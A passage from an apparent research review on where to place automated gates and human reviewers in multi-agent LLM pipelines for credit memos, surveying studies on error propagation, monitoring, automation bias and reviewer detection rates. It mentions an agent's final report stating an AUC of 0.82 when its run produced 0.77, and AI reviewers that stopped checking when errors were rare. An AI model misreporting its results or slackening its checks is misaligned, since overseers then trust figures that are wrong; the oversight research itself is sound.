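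The three gates tended to miss the same errors. If their misses had been independent, 10.6 per cent of errors would have passed all three (24.6 per cent times 48.3 per cent times 89.3 per cent). Singh and Pawar compare this prediction with the 16.2 per cent of errors that survived. A fairer comparison is with the 23.1 per cent that passed every gate, because some of those errors later dropped out of the text without being caught. The gate after extraction missed 85 errors, and the two later gates together caught only 5 of them. With independent misses, the gate after calculation alone would have caught about 44. All three gates ran the same program against the same answers, so a rounded or reformatted figure that got past one could easily get past the others. The previous section described the same risk when two officers read the same memo.

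The later gates may also have helped by repeating warnings that had not worked the first time. After the first gate had flagged 261 errors, about 243 planted figures were still in the calculating agent's output. The gate had missed at most 85 of those, so the agent repeated at least 158 figures that had already been marked as wrong. Most of them disappeared only after the next gate and the next agent. Singh and Pawar recommend paying for the gate after extraction before any other, but they never ran the chain with that gate alone, so its separate effect on how many errors survive is unknown.

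Catching an error did not always repair the report. In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate flagged an error, the agents removed the false figure without adding the correct one. These omissions account for much of the lower quality score. The score measured only internal consistency, so a fluent report containing a false figure of $71.2 billion could score higher than an accurate report with a figure missing. In a credit memo, a missing figure may even be useful because it gives the credit officer something to ask about.

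The design also favours early gates. Singh and Pawar planted every error straight after extraction, so the experiment excludes mistakes by the calculating agent and customer contracts invented by the writing agent. In the previous section's example, 50 of the 90 errors arose at those later steps. The experiment's gates also worked from the correct answers, which a bank does not have for a new borrower. A real gate would have to work from the accounts and would make some mistakes.

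Finally, the planted errors all changed existing numbers, whereas the extraction agent in the packaging loan left one out. A program that looks up each reported figure in the accounts would find the $14 million of bank borrowings and pass the table despite the omission.

### Where an error does the most damage

*Sherlock*, a paper by a team at Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin, covers errors that start later in the chain. The team ran each workflow normally, then planted a fault at one step, reran everything after it and measured how far the final answer's accuracy fell. They repeated this for every step. Each step's vulnerability score was its average fall in accuracy.

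The team planted three types of fault. They replaced the agent's instructions, as if it had misunderstood its job (29 per cent), deleted part or all of what earlier agents had passed on (19 per cent), or replaced the agent's output with a wrong one (53 per cent). They took these rough proportions from an earlier study of how multi-agent systems fail. They collected more than 15,000 runs from over 100 workflows. The tasks were instruction-following, mathematics and coding, and none involved finance.

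Faults at the final step did the most damage because no later step could correct them. Faults at the first step came second, since a misreading of the task could affect everything after it. Faults in between did the least damage because later steps often corrected them. Among the middle steps, those that merged many inputs were the most vulnerable, while the number of agents a step passed its work to made almost no difference.

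*Sherlock*'s placement rule follows from this ranking. It puts a gate on the final step, then the first, then the middle steps with the most inputs, until the budget runs out. For the packaging loan, a bank with a budget for two gates would check the finished memo and the extracted table. A third gate would go on the middle agent that combines the most inputs, such as one that writes the narrative from ratios, industry reports and factory visit notes.

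These gates were language models that criticised an output, compared several attempts or debated the answer, all without an answer key. A single gate could cost up to 53 times as much as the step it checked, and some made the answers worse. *Sherlock* therefore also learns which type of gate suits which task. The complete system raised accuracy by an average of 18.3 per cent over workflows with no gates, and its gates cost 26 per cent less than those chosen by a method that searches through many possible designs.

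To save time, *Sherlock* lets later agents carry on while a gate is still checking, and discards their work if the gate changes the output enough to matter. This cut the time to a fully checked answer by an average of 22 to 49 per cent, depending on the benchmark. A bank could do the same with a human reviewer. The agents would draft the whole memo while the analyst compares the table with the accounts, and the pipeline would wait for her verdict only before sending the memo to the credit officer. It is hard to decide which corrections justify a fresh draft. The team found that textual similarity was no guide in mathematics and coding, so for those tasks the system always redoes the later steps after a correction. A bank would be wise to do likewise, because a similarity measure could treat a correction of debt from $24 million to $36 million as minor when only two digits change.

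The two papers seem to give opposite advice on where to place review. Singh and Pawar call the gate before the last agent hard to justify when resources are short, whereas *Sherlock* gives the end of the chain first priority for checks. Most of the conflict comes from where the errors began. Singh and Pawar planted all of theirs at the start, so an early gate had the most errors to catch. *Sherlock* also planted faults in the last step, which no early gate could have caught. It also measured the damage a fault does, while Singh and Pawar measured how easily a check finds it. Both sets of results support a gate on the first step. A gate on the last step is worth having if that step makes its own mistakes, a case Singh and Pawar didn't test.

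The origin of the errors doesn't explain why later steps often repaired an earlier fault in *Sherlock*'s workflows, while the agents after extraction in the financial chain built ratios and explanations on the false figures.

### What the later agents can see

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*. Re-derivability is how much of what an agent needs can be rebuilt from the original problem. They gave 120 mathematical word problems to a chain of four agents and planted a false intermediate step and a wrong answer in the first agent's output. They then varied how many of the later agents could see the original problem.

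On the researchers' main model, the chain solved 21 per cent of the problems when no later agent saw the original problem. Showing the original to only the agent after the fault raised this to 53 per cent, and showing it to all three later agents raised it to 60 per cent. Accuracy also rose on the three other models they tested. The benefit shrank when the researchers replaced the words of the problem with blanks, so the longer prompt alone does not explain the full gain.

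Bu and colleagues also added an inspecting agent to look for the fault. An inspector that could see the original problem scored 36 to 61 percentage points higher than one that could not. Without the problem, the inspector changed no answers on two of the four models, and on the other two it lowered the accuracy of fault-free chains by 19 and 13 points. The checking agent in the packaging loan is close to an inspector without the problem, since it never opens the accounts. Giving it every message from the earlier agents would not make up for the missing accounts. In a separate test, Bu and colleagues passed on the earlier agents' outputs without the problem, and the chain recovered no better, because those outputs contained the fault.

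This fits the rest of the disagreement. Singh and Pawar's later agents had no filings, so they could not reconstruct the correct figure. Later steps in *Sherlock*'s workflows may have had more information to work from, although *Sherlock* did not vary this. Bu and colleagues tested only small open models, one kind of fault and problems with definite answers, and they describe the inspector comparison as exploratory. Even with no fault planted, their chain did worse than a single call to the same model for three of the four models, so dividing the work can itself worsen results.

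Missing information can be harder to notice than false information. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran agent systems more than 29,000 times while delaying, losing or damaging the messages between agents. About 21 per cent of the failures they could fully trace gave no immediate signal, but the share was 76 per cent when the fault had removed only part of a message. The missing $12 million is a similar omission, though it was caused by a misreading and not a lost message, and it is hard to notice because a table with one loan missing still looks complete.

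The position of the fault mattered here too. In administrative tasks, Zhou and colleagues compared losing a tool's result with losing the evidence on its way to the agent that verifies or decides. Strictly sequential chains succeeded in 35 to 76 per cent of runs after losing a tool's result, depending on the model, but never after losing the evidence. A flatter arrangement succeeded in at least 94 per cent of runs after losing the evidence, mainly because the deciding agent could get it by another route. Across all the tasks, switching to the flat arrangement turned 19 to 27 per cent of failed runs into successes, while switching to a different language model did so for less than 5 per cent. A bank may therefore gain more from giving the deciding agent a second route to the accounts than from using a better model.

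*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces errors in 95 failed agent runs where no faults were planted. The first visible symptom appeared a median of 5 recorded steps, such as handoffs, after the original error. In one collection of failure logs, invented facts surfaced after a median of 5 steps and misread observations after 8.5, though the second figure comes from only ten cases. The mistake in the packaging loan was a misread footnote, so a chain of four agents might finish before any symptom appeared. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often later agents corrected a mistake.

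A bank would rather predict how errors spread in its own pipeline than use rates measured in another. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models how factual errors pass along a chain, using a coefficient that is larger when errors persist and smaller when they fade. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure each agent separately. They run the same task with and without a planted error, record how much the agent's input and output change, and combine the results along the chain. In a much simplified version, if the calculating agent passes on 90 per cent of a discrepancy and the writing agent passes on half of what it receives, 45 per cent of the original discrepancy reaches the memo.

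Their full method tracks four kinds of error, including factual mistakes and departures from the source, and allows one kind to turn into another. Across six types of workflow, its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effect, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. The correlation for a direct statistical regression was 0.47. Yu and colleagues then used the method to choose which agent should receive extra evidence from a document search. Accuracy was on average 19 percentage points higher than in the same system with no search, and the system processed 16 per cent more text. The tasks were general-knowledge and reasoning questions, and language models scored the discrepancies, so a bank would have to repeat the measurements on its own documents, which it could do one agent at a time before going live.

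### When every check passes and the result is still wrong

These experiments all look for errors in individual cases, but some failures exist only across many cases. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) show how a set of credit agents can pass every individual check while the bank as a whole approves far fewer people from one group. The three work at Santander's AI laboratory but do not claim that the bank runs such a system.

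Their argument starts with two groups of applicants who are equally creditworthy. People in one group have long credit records. People in the other have short ones, known as thin files, so the bank's estimates of their creditworthiness are less certain. Each agent plays safe by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty:

score = estimated creditworthiness − (caution × uncertainty)

In one example, two applicants each have an estimated creditworthiness of 0.60. The agent multiplies the uncertainty of each estimate by its caution of 0.3 and subtracts the result as a penalty. Its approval threshold is 0.45. The applicant with a long credit history has an uncertainty of 0.30, scores 0.51 and gets the loan. The applicant with little credit history has an uncertainty of 0.65, scores about 0.41 and is refused. The check on each agent tests whether applicants with the same score get the same decision.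 They always do, so the agent passes, even though the penalty has already treated equally good borrowers differently.

The researchers then simulated 200 such agents whose caution grew in response to a shared signal about losses on the loan book. The gap between the two groups' approval rates widened from 5 to 41 percentage points, but no check failed. When a monitor tracked the gap itself and restricted the most cautious agents whenever it exceeded 5 points, the gap stayed at 5.2 points.

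The simulation shows what can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. The agents were formulas, not language models, and the data were synthetic. The simulation's settings pushed caution upwards, so the gap was bound to grow. The monitor also detected the gap immediately and without error. A real bank may not know which group each applicant belongs to, and would have to wait for enough decisions to detect a gap. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that the effect sizes will not carry over to real lending.

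Any checkpoint on a single case is limited in what it can catch, and this follows from the logic of the problem, without the simulation. An analyst at the handoff would find that the thin-file applicant's figures match the documents. A credit officer at final sign-off would read a consistent memo that follows the bank's policy. An end-to-end rerun from the original documents would reach the same refusal, because each step followed its rules. To find the problem, someone has to compare approval rates across hundreds or thousands of finished cases. Rereading twenty old memos would probably not reveal it unless the reviewer was already looking for the uncertainty penalty.

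Monitoring only for prohibited decisions can also delay detection. In a second simulation, the researchers compared an alarm that counted prohibited decisions with one that measured how far the overall mix of decisions had moved from what was expected. At similar false alarm rates, the alarm on the overall mix went off a median of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 steps for the alarm on prohibited decisions. The broader alarm had this advantage because the researchers built the simulation so that harmless decisions shifted first. A lender that tracked how often its agents approve, refuse and escalate might get a similar warning, provided that the mix changes before the harm occurs and someone is responsible for investigating the change.

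## Experiments on people who review AI output

Planted errors show where in a pipeline a mistake is still visible, but not whether a credit officer would notice it. The usual fear is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Psychologists studied it in aviation well before language models existed, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites later work from medicine, recruitment, the military and public administration. The bias comes partly from the system's design and partly from the reviewer's motivation and workplace, and these causes can reinforce one another.

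Automation bias is hard to prove from a bank's records because, for many decisions, nobody knows the right answer. An officer who approves 98 of 100 memos may be approving them without checking, or 98 of the memos may have been good. Experimenters avoid this problem by using questions with known answers or by randomly assigning the advice people receive. They find a lot of automation bias, but they also find people who overrule correct machine advice, which also costs banks money.

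### Bankers with a fair adviser and a biased one

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in 2023 with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources. First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. In the lending version, each applicant received a loan worth €4.30, saw it triple, and chose how much to send back. The researchers then trained two AI models to predict who would repay well. The "generic" model used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

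Each banker then chose between two applicants twelve times, and earned whatever one of the chosen applicants had sent back. About a third of the professionals decided alone, a third had the fair model's advice and a third had the generic model's. The advice came with a grade for each characteristic, which showed what had counted for or against an applicant. The team also warned people with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

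The warning did not make participants more sceptical. They were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and they followed neither very closely. When one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always taking the advice, but those with an AI earned no more than those without one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

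The models had only a weak influence on people's decisions, but it still changed who got the money or the job. Professionals who decided alone favoured women over men. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model, which also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. People can therefore pass on some of a model's bias even if they resist its advice most of the time.

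EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary of the experiment, concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim more firmly than the second, because it did not measure what would have happened if the generic model had decided alone. That model strongly favoured men, and people ignored it so often that they probably reduced the effect of its bias a good deal. But they reduced the effect of the fair model's advice just as much, so they were not picking out the bad advice.

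The comparison is also relevant to where to place human review, because a person changed the outcomes by removing two inputs before the model went into use, while a warning and the power to override each decision did not stop the generic model from influencing the outcomes. Removing the inputs lowered the lending model's accuracy from 91.7 to 84.5 per cent and did not eliminate the professionals' preference for some nationalities over others.

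In later interviews, thirteen of the participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer advice on when to override an AI, and for feedback on how their decisions had turned out. A bank can write the advice quickly, but a credit officer may wait years to learn whether a five-year loan was a mistake.

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports experiments on lending and pretrial release that used online participants instead of professionals. People who saw an algorithm's risk assessment showed additional bias and became more averse to risk, according to *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, the NeurIPS summary of a talk by Chen. Advice can thus change how people weigh a case as well as which answer they pick. In lending,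 extra caution is easy to miss because a bank records its losses on bad loans but never sees the profit it would have made on good loans it refused.

### What a lender knows that the model doesn't

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, found a case where giving lenders more discretion helped, although a bank might do better to take discretion away from people who can't tell good advice from bad. The lenders were 428 trade creditors, suppliers that let business customers pay later, with close to 500,000 customers between them. All of them used a platform that gave them a machine-generated credit score and a recommended credit limit for each customer.

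The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider, set at the model's recommended limit, which they could move up or down to reflect their expertise and private information. The other half kept the old screen but could still lend more or less than the model advised, so the experiment compares more discretion with less rather than people with machines. Deviations from the recommended limits grew 18 per cent more among lenders with the slider.

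Those lenders' customers later paid better and had better credit scores. The gain in credit quality came entirely from very opaque firms, which were private companies with no public accounts and no social media presence. The two groups of lenders did equally well with all other firms, public and private. The lenders' own knowledge apparently added to the model's assessment only when a firm had no such public information for the model to use.

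When several lenders were competing for a customer, the slider made credit quality worse but led to more future orders from that customer. The lenders may have deliberately accepted the extra risk to win business. A credit model trained only to predict late payment doesn't account for those future orders. A bank also can't tell from the repayment record alone whether an officer who overrode the model made an error or had a different aim.

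The result may not apply to bank loans, which are larger and last longer than a supplier's bill. The experiment was also too short to show long-run effects. The paper discloses that Costello served on the advisory board of the company that ran the platform.

*Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, supports the opposite conclusion. Loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2 per cent higher profits and had 6.8 per cent lower default rates than loans underwritten by people. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans, but their performance fell on riskier and more complex loans while the algorithm's stayed fairly steady. The gap was also wider near the approval thresholds where underwriters' interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's, as they might if underwriters earned a bonus for each loan.

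This is a problem for the common escalation rule of letting the machine handle easy cases and sending hard ones to a person. In car lending, that rule would have sent people the loans they handled worst. The two experiments are compatible if "hard" can mean two things. A loan may be hard because it has many interacting terms, which an algorithm can weigh more consistently than a tired underwriter, or because an important fact is missing from the data. The lenders in Costello and colleagues' experiment helped when facts were missing. In the packaging loan, the customer told the credit officer during her factory visit that he plans to retire. That is a very good reason to involve her, while a dense set of covenants is not in itself a reason.

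Later evidence from small-business lending fits this reading. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied the records of a financial technology company whose loan officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit beyond the recommendation when they used more soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to record in a database, such as the reason for a bad month. They added less when their incentives conflicted with the lender's. The study had no random assignment, so the loans that involved soft information may have differed in other ways.

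In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Such encouragement is easy for a lender to give, but whether it would work on a finished credit memo depends on whether the officer has the accounts she needs to check her doubts.

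### How many wrong answers reviewers catch

Most of the loan experiments test whether people take advice, and none of the results above measures the share of errors people catch in written analysis. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, come closer to measuring this. They gave people a language model's answers to difficult questions and told them the model was usually but not always right.

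Recchia and colleagues were responding to an earlier, more hopeful experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who could chat with a language model outscored both the model alone and people alone. When they reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The participants may have succeeded by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the others. That resembles what the trade creditors did with the slider, and it works only if people know something the model doesn't.

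Recchia and colleagues therefore chose subjects that few participants would know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. In their first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions. For each question, they gave an answer and said how confident they were, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The model was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

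The participants scored 55 per cent alone and 71 per cent after the conversation. They would have scored 75 per cent by accepting all the model's answers, so their review did more harm than good. Each of the 192 participants faced one wrong answer, and 72 of them ended up with the right one, a hit rate of 37.5 per cent. The overall score implies that they also rejected roughly 100 of the 576 right answers, a false alarm rate of about 18 per cent. These rates give a signal detection sensitivity of about 0.6, compared with 2.12 for the invented reviewer in the section on calculation.

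Even the figure of 72 successes overstates how well the reviewers did. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer in the conversation, although it had answered wrongly when the researchers tested it beforehand. In 12 more, the participant learned nothing useful, misclicked, already knew the answer or broke the rules by looking it up. That leaves 40 cases, about a fifth of the wrong answers, in which people caught the error by questioning the model. They mostly did this by finding contradictions in its responses, or by approaching the question from several angles and piecing the results together.

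Looking for contradictions is an unreliable way to catch errors in a credit pipeline. The packaging memo has none. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, and Recchia and colleagues expect the tactic to fail against a model whose mistakes are consistent with one another. But their participants were not specialists and had no documents to check, so an analyst who has the accounts should do much better than 37.5 per cent, though the experiment didn't measure how much better.

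Other evidence suggests that the low score is not unique to this task. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments, in which people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination led to losses in making decisions but gains in creating content. It also outperformed both the person and the AI alone when the person was the better of the two. A banker may therefore use her time better by drafting the risk narrative with the agent than by ruling on its finished draft.

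### More research, more confidence

Recchia and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether reviewers would do better with more time and a way to look things up. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions in the same subjects. For each question, they stated their initial view, read a reasoned answer from GPT-4 that was again right three times in four, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, for a total of about 16 hours of research per person.

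They scored 74 per cent, about what the model scored alone. The research also made them more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what people already believe. If an answer contains four true claims and a false conclusion, a reader who looks up the true claims finds support each time and grows surer of the conclusion. A credit officer could make the same mistake with the packaging memo by confirming the sales figure, the profit and the $14 million of bank borrowings before signing.

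Ten more people did the research without ever seeing an AI answer. Their average was 73 per cent, almost the same, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two scored 50 and 58 per cent. The group was small and recruited separately, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it holds, seeing an AI's answer moves reviewers' accuracy closer to the AI's, which helps weak reviewers but lowers the accuracy of strong ones, who are presumably the people a bank trusts with final sign-off.

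### Remedies for weak review

Recchia and colleagues' most promising remedy was to make the model argue both sides. Half of the people in the chat experiment read the model's case for each of the two answers before questioning it. They moved less readily towards the model's own answer, and they were more accurate than the others when that answer was wrong. This gain came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it. People who read both cases scored 73 per cent in total, against 69 per cent for the others, but the planned tests found no significant overall benefit. Their stated confidence also matched their accuracy less well.

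A bank could have a second agent write the case against each loan. This would help when a memo focuses on the wrong risks. It would do little about the packaging loan if the second agent used the same table as the agent arguing for approval, because both cases would start from $24 million of debt.

Explaining how the AI reached its answer seems to be a weaker remedy. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment saw the grade behind each recommendation, but still gave the biased model as much weight as the fair one. Every group saw the grades, so that experiment can't show whether they helped a little.

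Guidance on what to check did not help either. Half of the freelancers received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people test its answer. They scored 73 per cent, no better than those without the list. Among the people recruited first, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse, at 72 per cent against 74 per cent. Specialists judged that only about 40 per cent of the questions were likely to be useful to a non-expert. A checklist written by the agent under review may direct reviewers to what the agent already considered, and is unlikely to mention, for example, a footnote the agent overlooked.

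Bonuses had little visible effect. In the chat experiment, people who knew they could earn a £6 bonus for good questioning did no better than people who didn't know about it. The later freelancers earned $15 for every correct answer, and their confidence in wrong answers still rose after research. The list of questions was no longer harmful for them, but the researchers had also changed the instructions, so the bonus may not be the reason.

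### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A bank could ask reviewers to answer before they see the agents' conclusions, so that those conclusions can't sway their initial answer. But everyone in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments gave an initial answer, and they still moved a long way from it. In the chat experiment, the probability participants gave to the model's answer rose from 53 to 81 per cent. They distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent, multiplying the odds on the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong.

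The experiments had no group that saw the model's answer immediately, so they do not measure the effect of making an initial judgment first. They do suggest that an initial judgment helps little when it is close to a guess, since people who scored 55 per cent alone had no reason to defend their answers. By contrast, if an analyst has read the accounts and written down $36 million of debt, and the agent's table shows $24 million, she has a specific difference to explain and knows which page her figure came from.

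This favours review at the handoff, where the task is small enough to do independently. The analyst could find total debt herself in a few minutes before opening the table. A credit officer at final sign-off would have to analyse the borrower from the beginning to form an independent first judgment, and the bank bought the pipeline to avoid that work. She could still write down her view of the borrower's two or three main risks before opening the memo.

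Hiding the memo is not quite enough, because, as Recchia and colleagues point out, a reviewer may be swayed by what she expects the model to say. If the pipeline recommends approval in nineteen cases out of twenty, she has a good idea of its recommendation before she opens the file.

### When errors are rare

A quarter of the model's answers in those experiments were wrong. A bank would not use a pipeline with that error rate, so its reviewers will see errors much less often and may catch a smaller share of them. Psychologists call this a prevalence effect. It can affect even diligent reviewers, because someone who has found nothing wrong in her last forty memos has good reason to think the next oddity is harmless.

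We can calculate the size of the effect for an ideal reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible and treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. Her best threshold is c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′, where p is the share of items that are wrong and d′ is her sensitivity. Every row below uses the earlier sensitivity of 2.12, so her ability stays the same.

| Items that are wrong | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
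|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 14% |
| 25% | 71% | 6% |
| 2% | 22% | 0.2% |

At an error rate of 2 per cent, the reviewer catches 4 of the 20 errors in 1,000 memos. She should be much stricter if a missed error does more harm than a false alarm, as it usually does in lending. But she hears about a false alarm the same afternoon, when a colleague complains about the delay, and may never hear about an error she missed. The AI reviewers in the bandages experiment also stopped checking when errors were rare enough. The figures in the table are calculated for an ideal reviewer rather than measured in bankers, whose thresholds may move less.

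A bank could raise the error rate by planting test errors among the real memos. If it added 60 faulty memos to the 1,000, about 7.5 per cent of what she reads would be wrong. The same formula gives a hit rate of 45 per cent, so she would catch 9 of the 20 real errors instead of 4. She would have to read 60 extra memos and would raise about 10 more false alarms. The bank would also learn her actual hit rate, which it can't get from real memos without redoing them.

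The calculation assumes that the reviewer can't tell planted errors from real ones. A program that changes figures at random will produce some absurd ones, and a reviewer who gets used to spotting those may not get better at noticing a loan missing from a table. Neither Gaudeul and colleagues nor Recchia and colleagues tested planted errors as a remedy, so their results can't be used to check the calculation. A bank would also need a reliable way to remove the memos with planted errors before anyone lent money based on them.

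### Many approvals in a row

Fatigue from long runs of approvals may also make a reviewer worse at spotting errors, as well as shift her threshold for flagging them. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops where computer scientists and psychologists checked an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

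Workshop participants preferred approaches that gave them some choice over where to look, such as concentrating on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to mark too generously. However, a reviewer who looks only where she expects the AI to be weak will miss errors elsewhere. Participants also wanted to know exactly what their job was, how the AI had reached its grades, and what their colleagues had found. The workshops recorded how people experienced the task but did not measure how many grading errors they caught, so the results don't show whether the approaches they preferred are effective.

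Workload itself may affect how well people review. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), which Recchia and colleagues cite, found that automation bias gets worse when people have more to keep in mind. The freelancers spread their 48 questions over weeks, whereas a credit officer may have thirty memos in a day. At 15 minutes each, those memos would take seven and a half hours, not counting time with customers. None of these studies compares the same reviewers under a heavy and a light load.

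The effect could cancel the benefit of a second checkpoint. In the example of 1,000 memos with 90 errors, a credit officer alone caught 56, and an analyst at the handoff followed by the officer caught 72. Suppose the bank saves the analyst's salary by having the officer do both checks, and the extra work lowers each of her hit rates by a quarter. She would then catch 24 extraction errors at the handoff and another 6 at the end, plus 9 calculation errors and 18 narrative errors. The total is 57, one more than she caught with a single check.

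### Moving the same reviewers along one pipeline

These experiments vary the advice, the aids and the amount of discretion, but they keep each participant at one position in the process. Comparing experiments doesn't isolate the effect of position either, because a freelancer researching Lojban and a supplier adjusting a credit limit differ in many other ways. The earlier calculation depended on hit rates of 80 per cent for an analyst at the handoff and 50 per cent for an officer at final sign-off, and these therefore remain guesses.

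A bank could take its own measurements by planting errors in old memos and giving its credit staff three tasks: comparing the extracted table with the accounts, reading the finished memo alone, and reading the finished memo with the accounts attached. Each person would do all three in random order, with a different borrower and the same time limit for each. The third task matters most. If staff catch the missing $12 million when they have the accounts, the bank needs to attach the accounts to the memo but can leave the checkpoint where it is. If they still miss it, reading the memo is probably biasing their judgment, and an earlier checkpoint is justified.

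The bank would need about 36 errors at each position to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 80 and 50 per cent, at the usual level of statistical significance. It would need about 385 to detect a difference between 60 and 50 per cent. Both numbers rise if some reviewers are much better than others. If only 2 per cent of memos contained errors, even the smaller test would take 1,800 memos per position, so the bank would have to plant errors more often than they occur in real work. That would make reviewers more suspicious than usual and overstate their hit rates. Running the test at two rates of planted errors, say one faulty memo in four and one in twenty, would show how fast detection falls as errors become rarer, and whether it falls faster at the end of the pipeline than at the handoff.

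## Reports on agent systems built for bank analysis

Four published agent systems place the human reviewer at different points and show the reviewer different things. The systems build and validate models, draft suspicious activity reports, sort money-laundering alerts and assess loan applicants. Their builders had little evidence about which position works best, and none tested their choice against another.

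### Directing every step

*Agentic AI Systems Applied to Tasks in Financial Services* (Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan, 2025), from a research group at the US card company Discover Financial Services, describes the design with the closest supervision. A human expert directs two "crews" of agents. The modelling crew builds a statistical model, such as one that predicts which borrowers will default, and the model risk management crew validates it.

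In the modelling crew, the first agent fetches the data and sets a fifth of it aside for testing. The second looks for missing values, outliers and classes of unequal size. The third writes code to fill the gaps and put the variables on a common scale. The fourth tries several kinds of model, the fifth trains the best one, and the sixth scores it on the test data. Another agent then writes the documentation. The validation crew has four main agents. One compares the documentation with a modelling guide, one rebuilds the model to see whether it gets the same results, one examines which variables drive the predictions, and one feeds the model distorted data to see whether it fails.

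The pipeline stops at every handoff. The expert picks the next agent from a menu, adds instructions if she wishes, reads the result, and either sends the agent back or types "end" to move on. She can also read the code. When a crew has finished, a judge agent reviews its code and results and advises her, but doesn't make the decision.

Besides giving approval, the expert in the published logs tells the agents which variable to drop, how to fill missing values and which score to use when choosing between models. She therefore makes many of the decisions that a validator would later need to question.

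According to the log of one run on credit-risk data, she accepted all six modelling steps at the first attempt and sent back two of the four validation steps. In one of those two, the agent rebuilding the model crashed, and she told it which software library to load. In the other, the stress test finished without producing any results. She looked at the code, saw that the agent had never used the model to generate predictions, and ordered a new run.

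Both failures were easy to notice, because a crash prints an error message and a missing result leaves a gap. The log also seems to contain an error in the AUC that she let through. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good borrower. On one set of distorted data, the second run of the stress test produced an AUC of 0.77, but the agent's final report gave 0.82. The expert typed "end", and the judge concluded that the agents had "demonstrated proficiency in their tasks". The researchers may have introduced the mismatch when they prepared the log for publication. If it was in the original run, a person at a handoff missed a plausible but wrong number, even though the correct one was a few lines above it.

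Okpala and colleagues estimate a 1 to 10 per cent chance that an output will not match expectations, but do not explain the estimate. If this chance applies independently to each of the ten steps in that run, between 10 and 65 per cent of runs would contain at least one such output.

The crews ran on three public datasets. The table gives the results for the finished models, including those from a test in which an agent replaced the numerical inputs with random values.

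| Dataset | Cases caught | Flags that are real | Flags that are real, distorted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 81.6% | 97.6% | 54.1% |
| Card approval | about 99.9% | about 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Loan default | 72.4% | 97.2% | 52.2% |

The agents' models performed respectably against the alternatives. On the fraud data, a program that builds models automatically raised slightly fewer false flags than the agents' model but caught fewer frauds, only 70.4 per cent. On the loan data, the same program caught as many defaults as the agents' model but raised more false flags, and a popular solution by a human data scientist did slightly better than both. The scores don't show what the expert contributed, because the crews never ran without her.

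The near-perfect scores on card approval are suspicious. The model's most important inputs included whether the applicant had a work phone and a mobile phone, and replacing real input values with random ones barely affected its performance. Okpala and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned the patterns well. It could also mean that almost all the applicants belonged to one class, so a model could score about as well by giving everyone the same answer. Okpala and colleagues report that the classes were unequal, but not by how much. The expert, the judge and the validation crew could all have raised this, but the paper doesn't mention any of them doing so.

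The researchers report no comparison of approval at every step with approval of only the finished model, or with no approval. Running the same crews all three ways and counting the errors left each time could have shown whether approval at every step is worthwhile. The researchers also do not say how many errors the expert caught across the three datasets or how long she spent.

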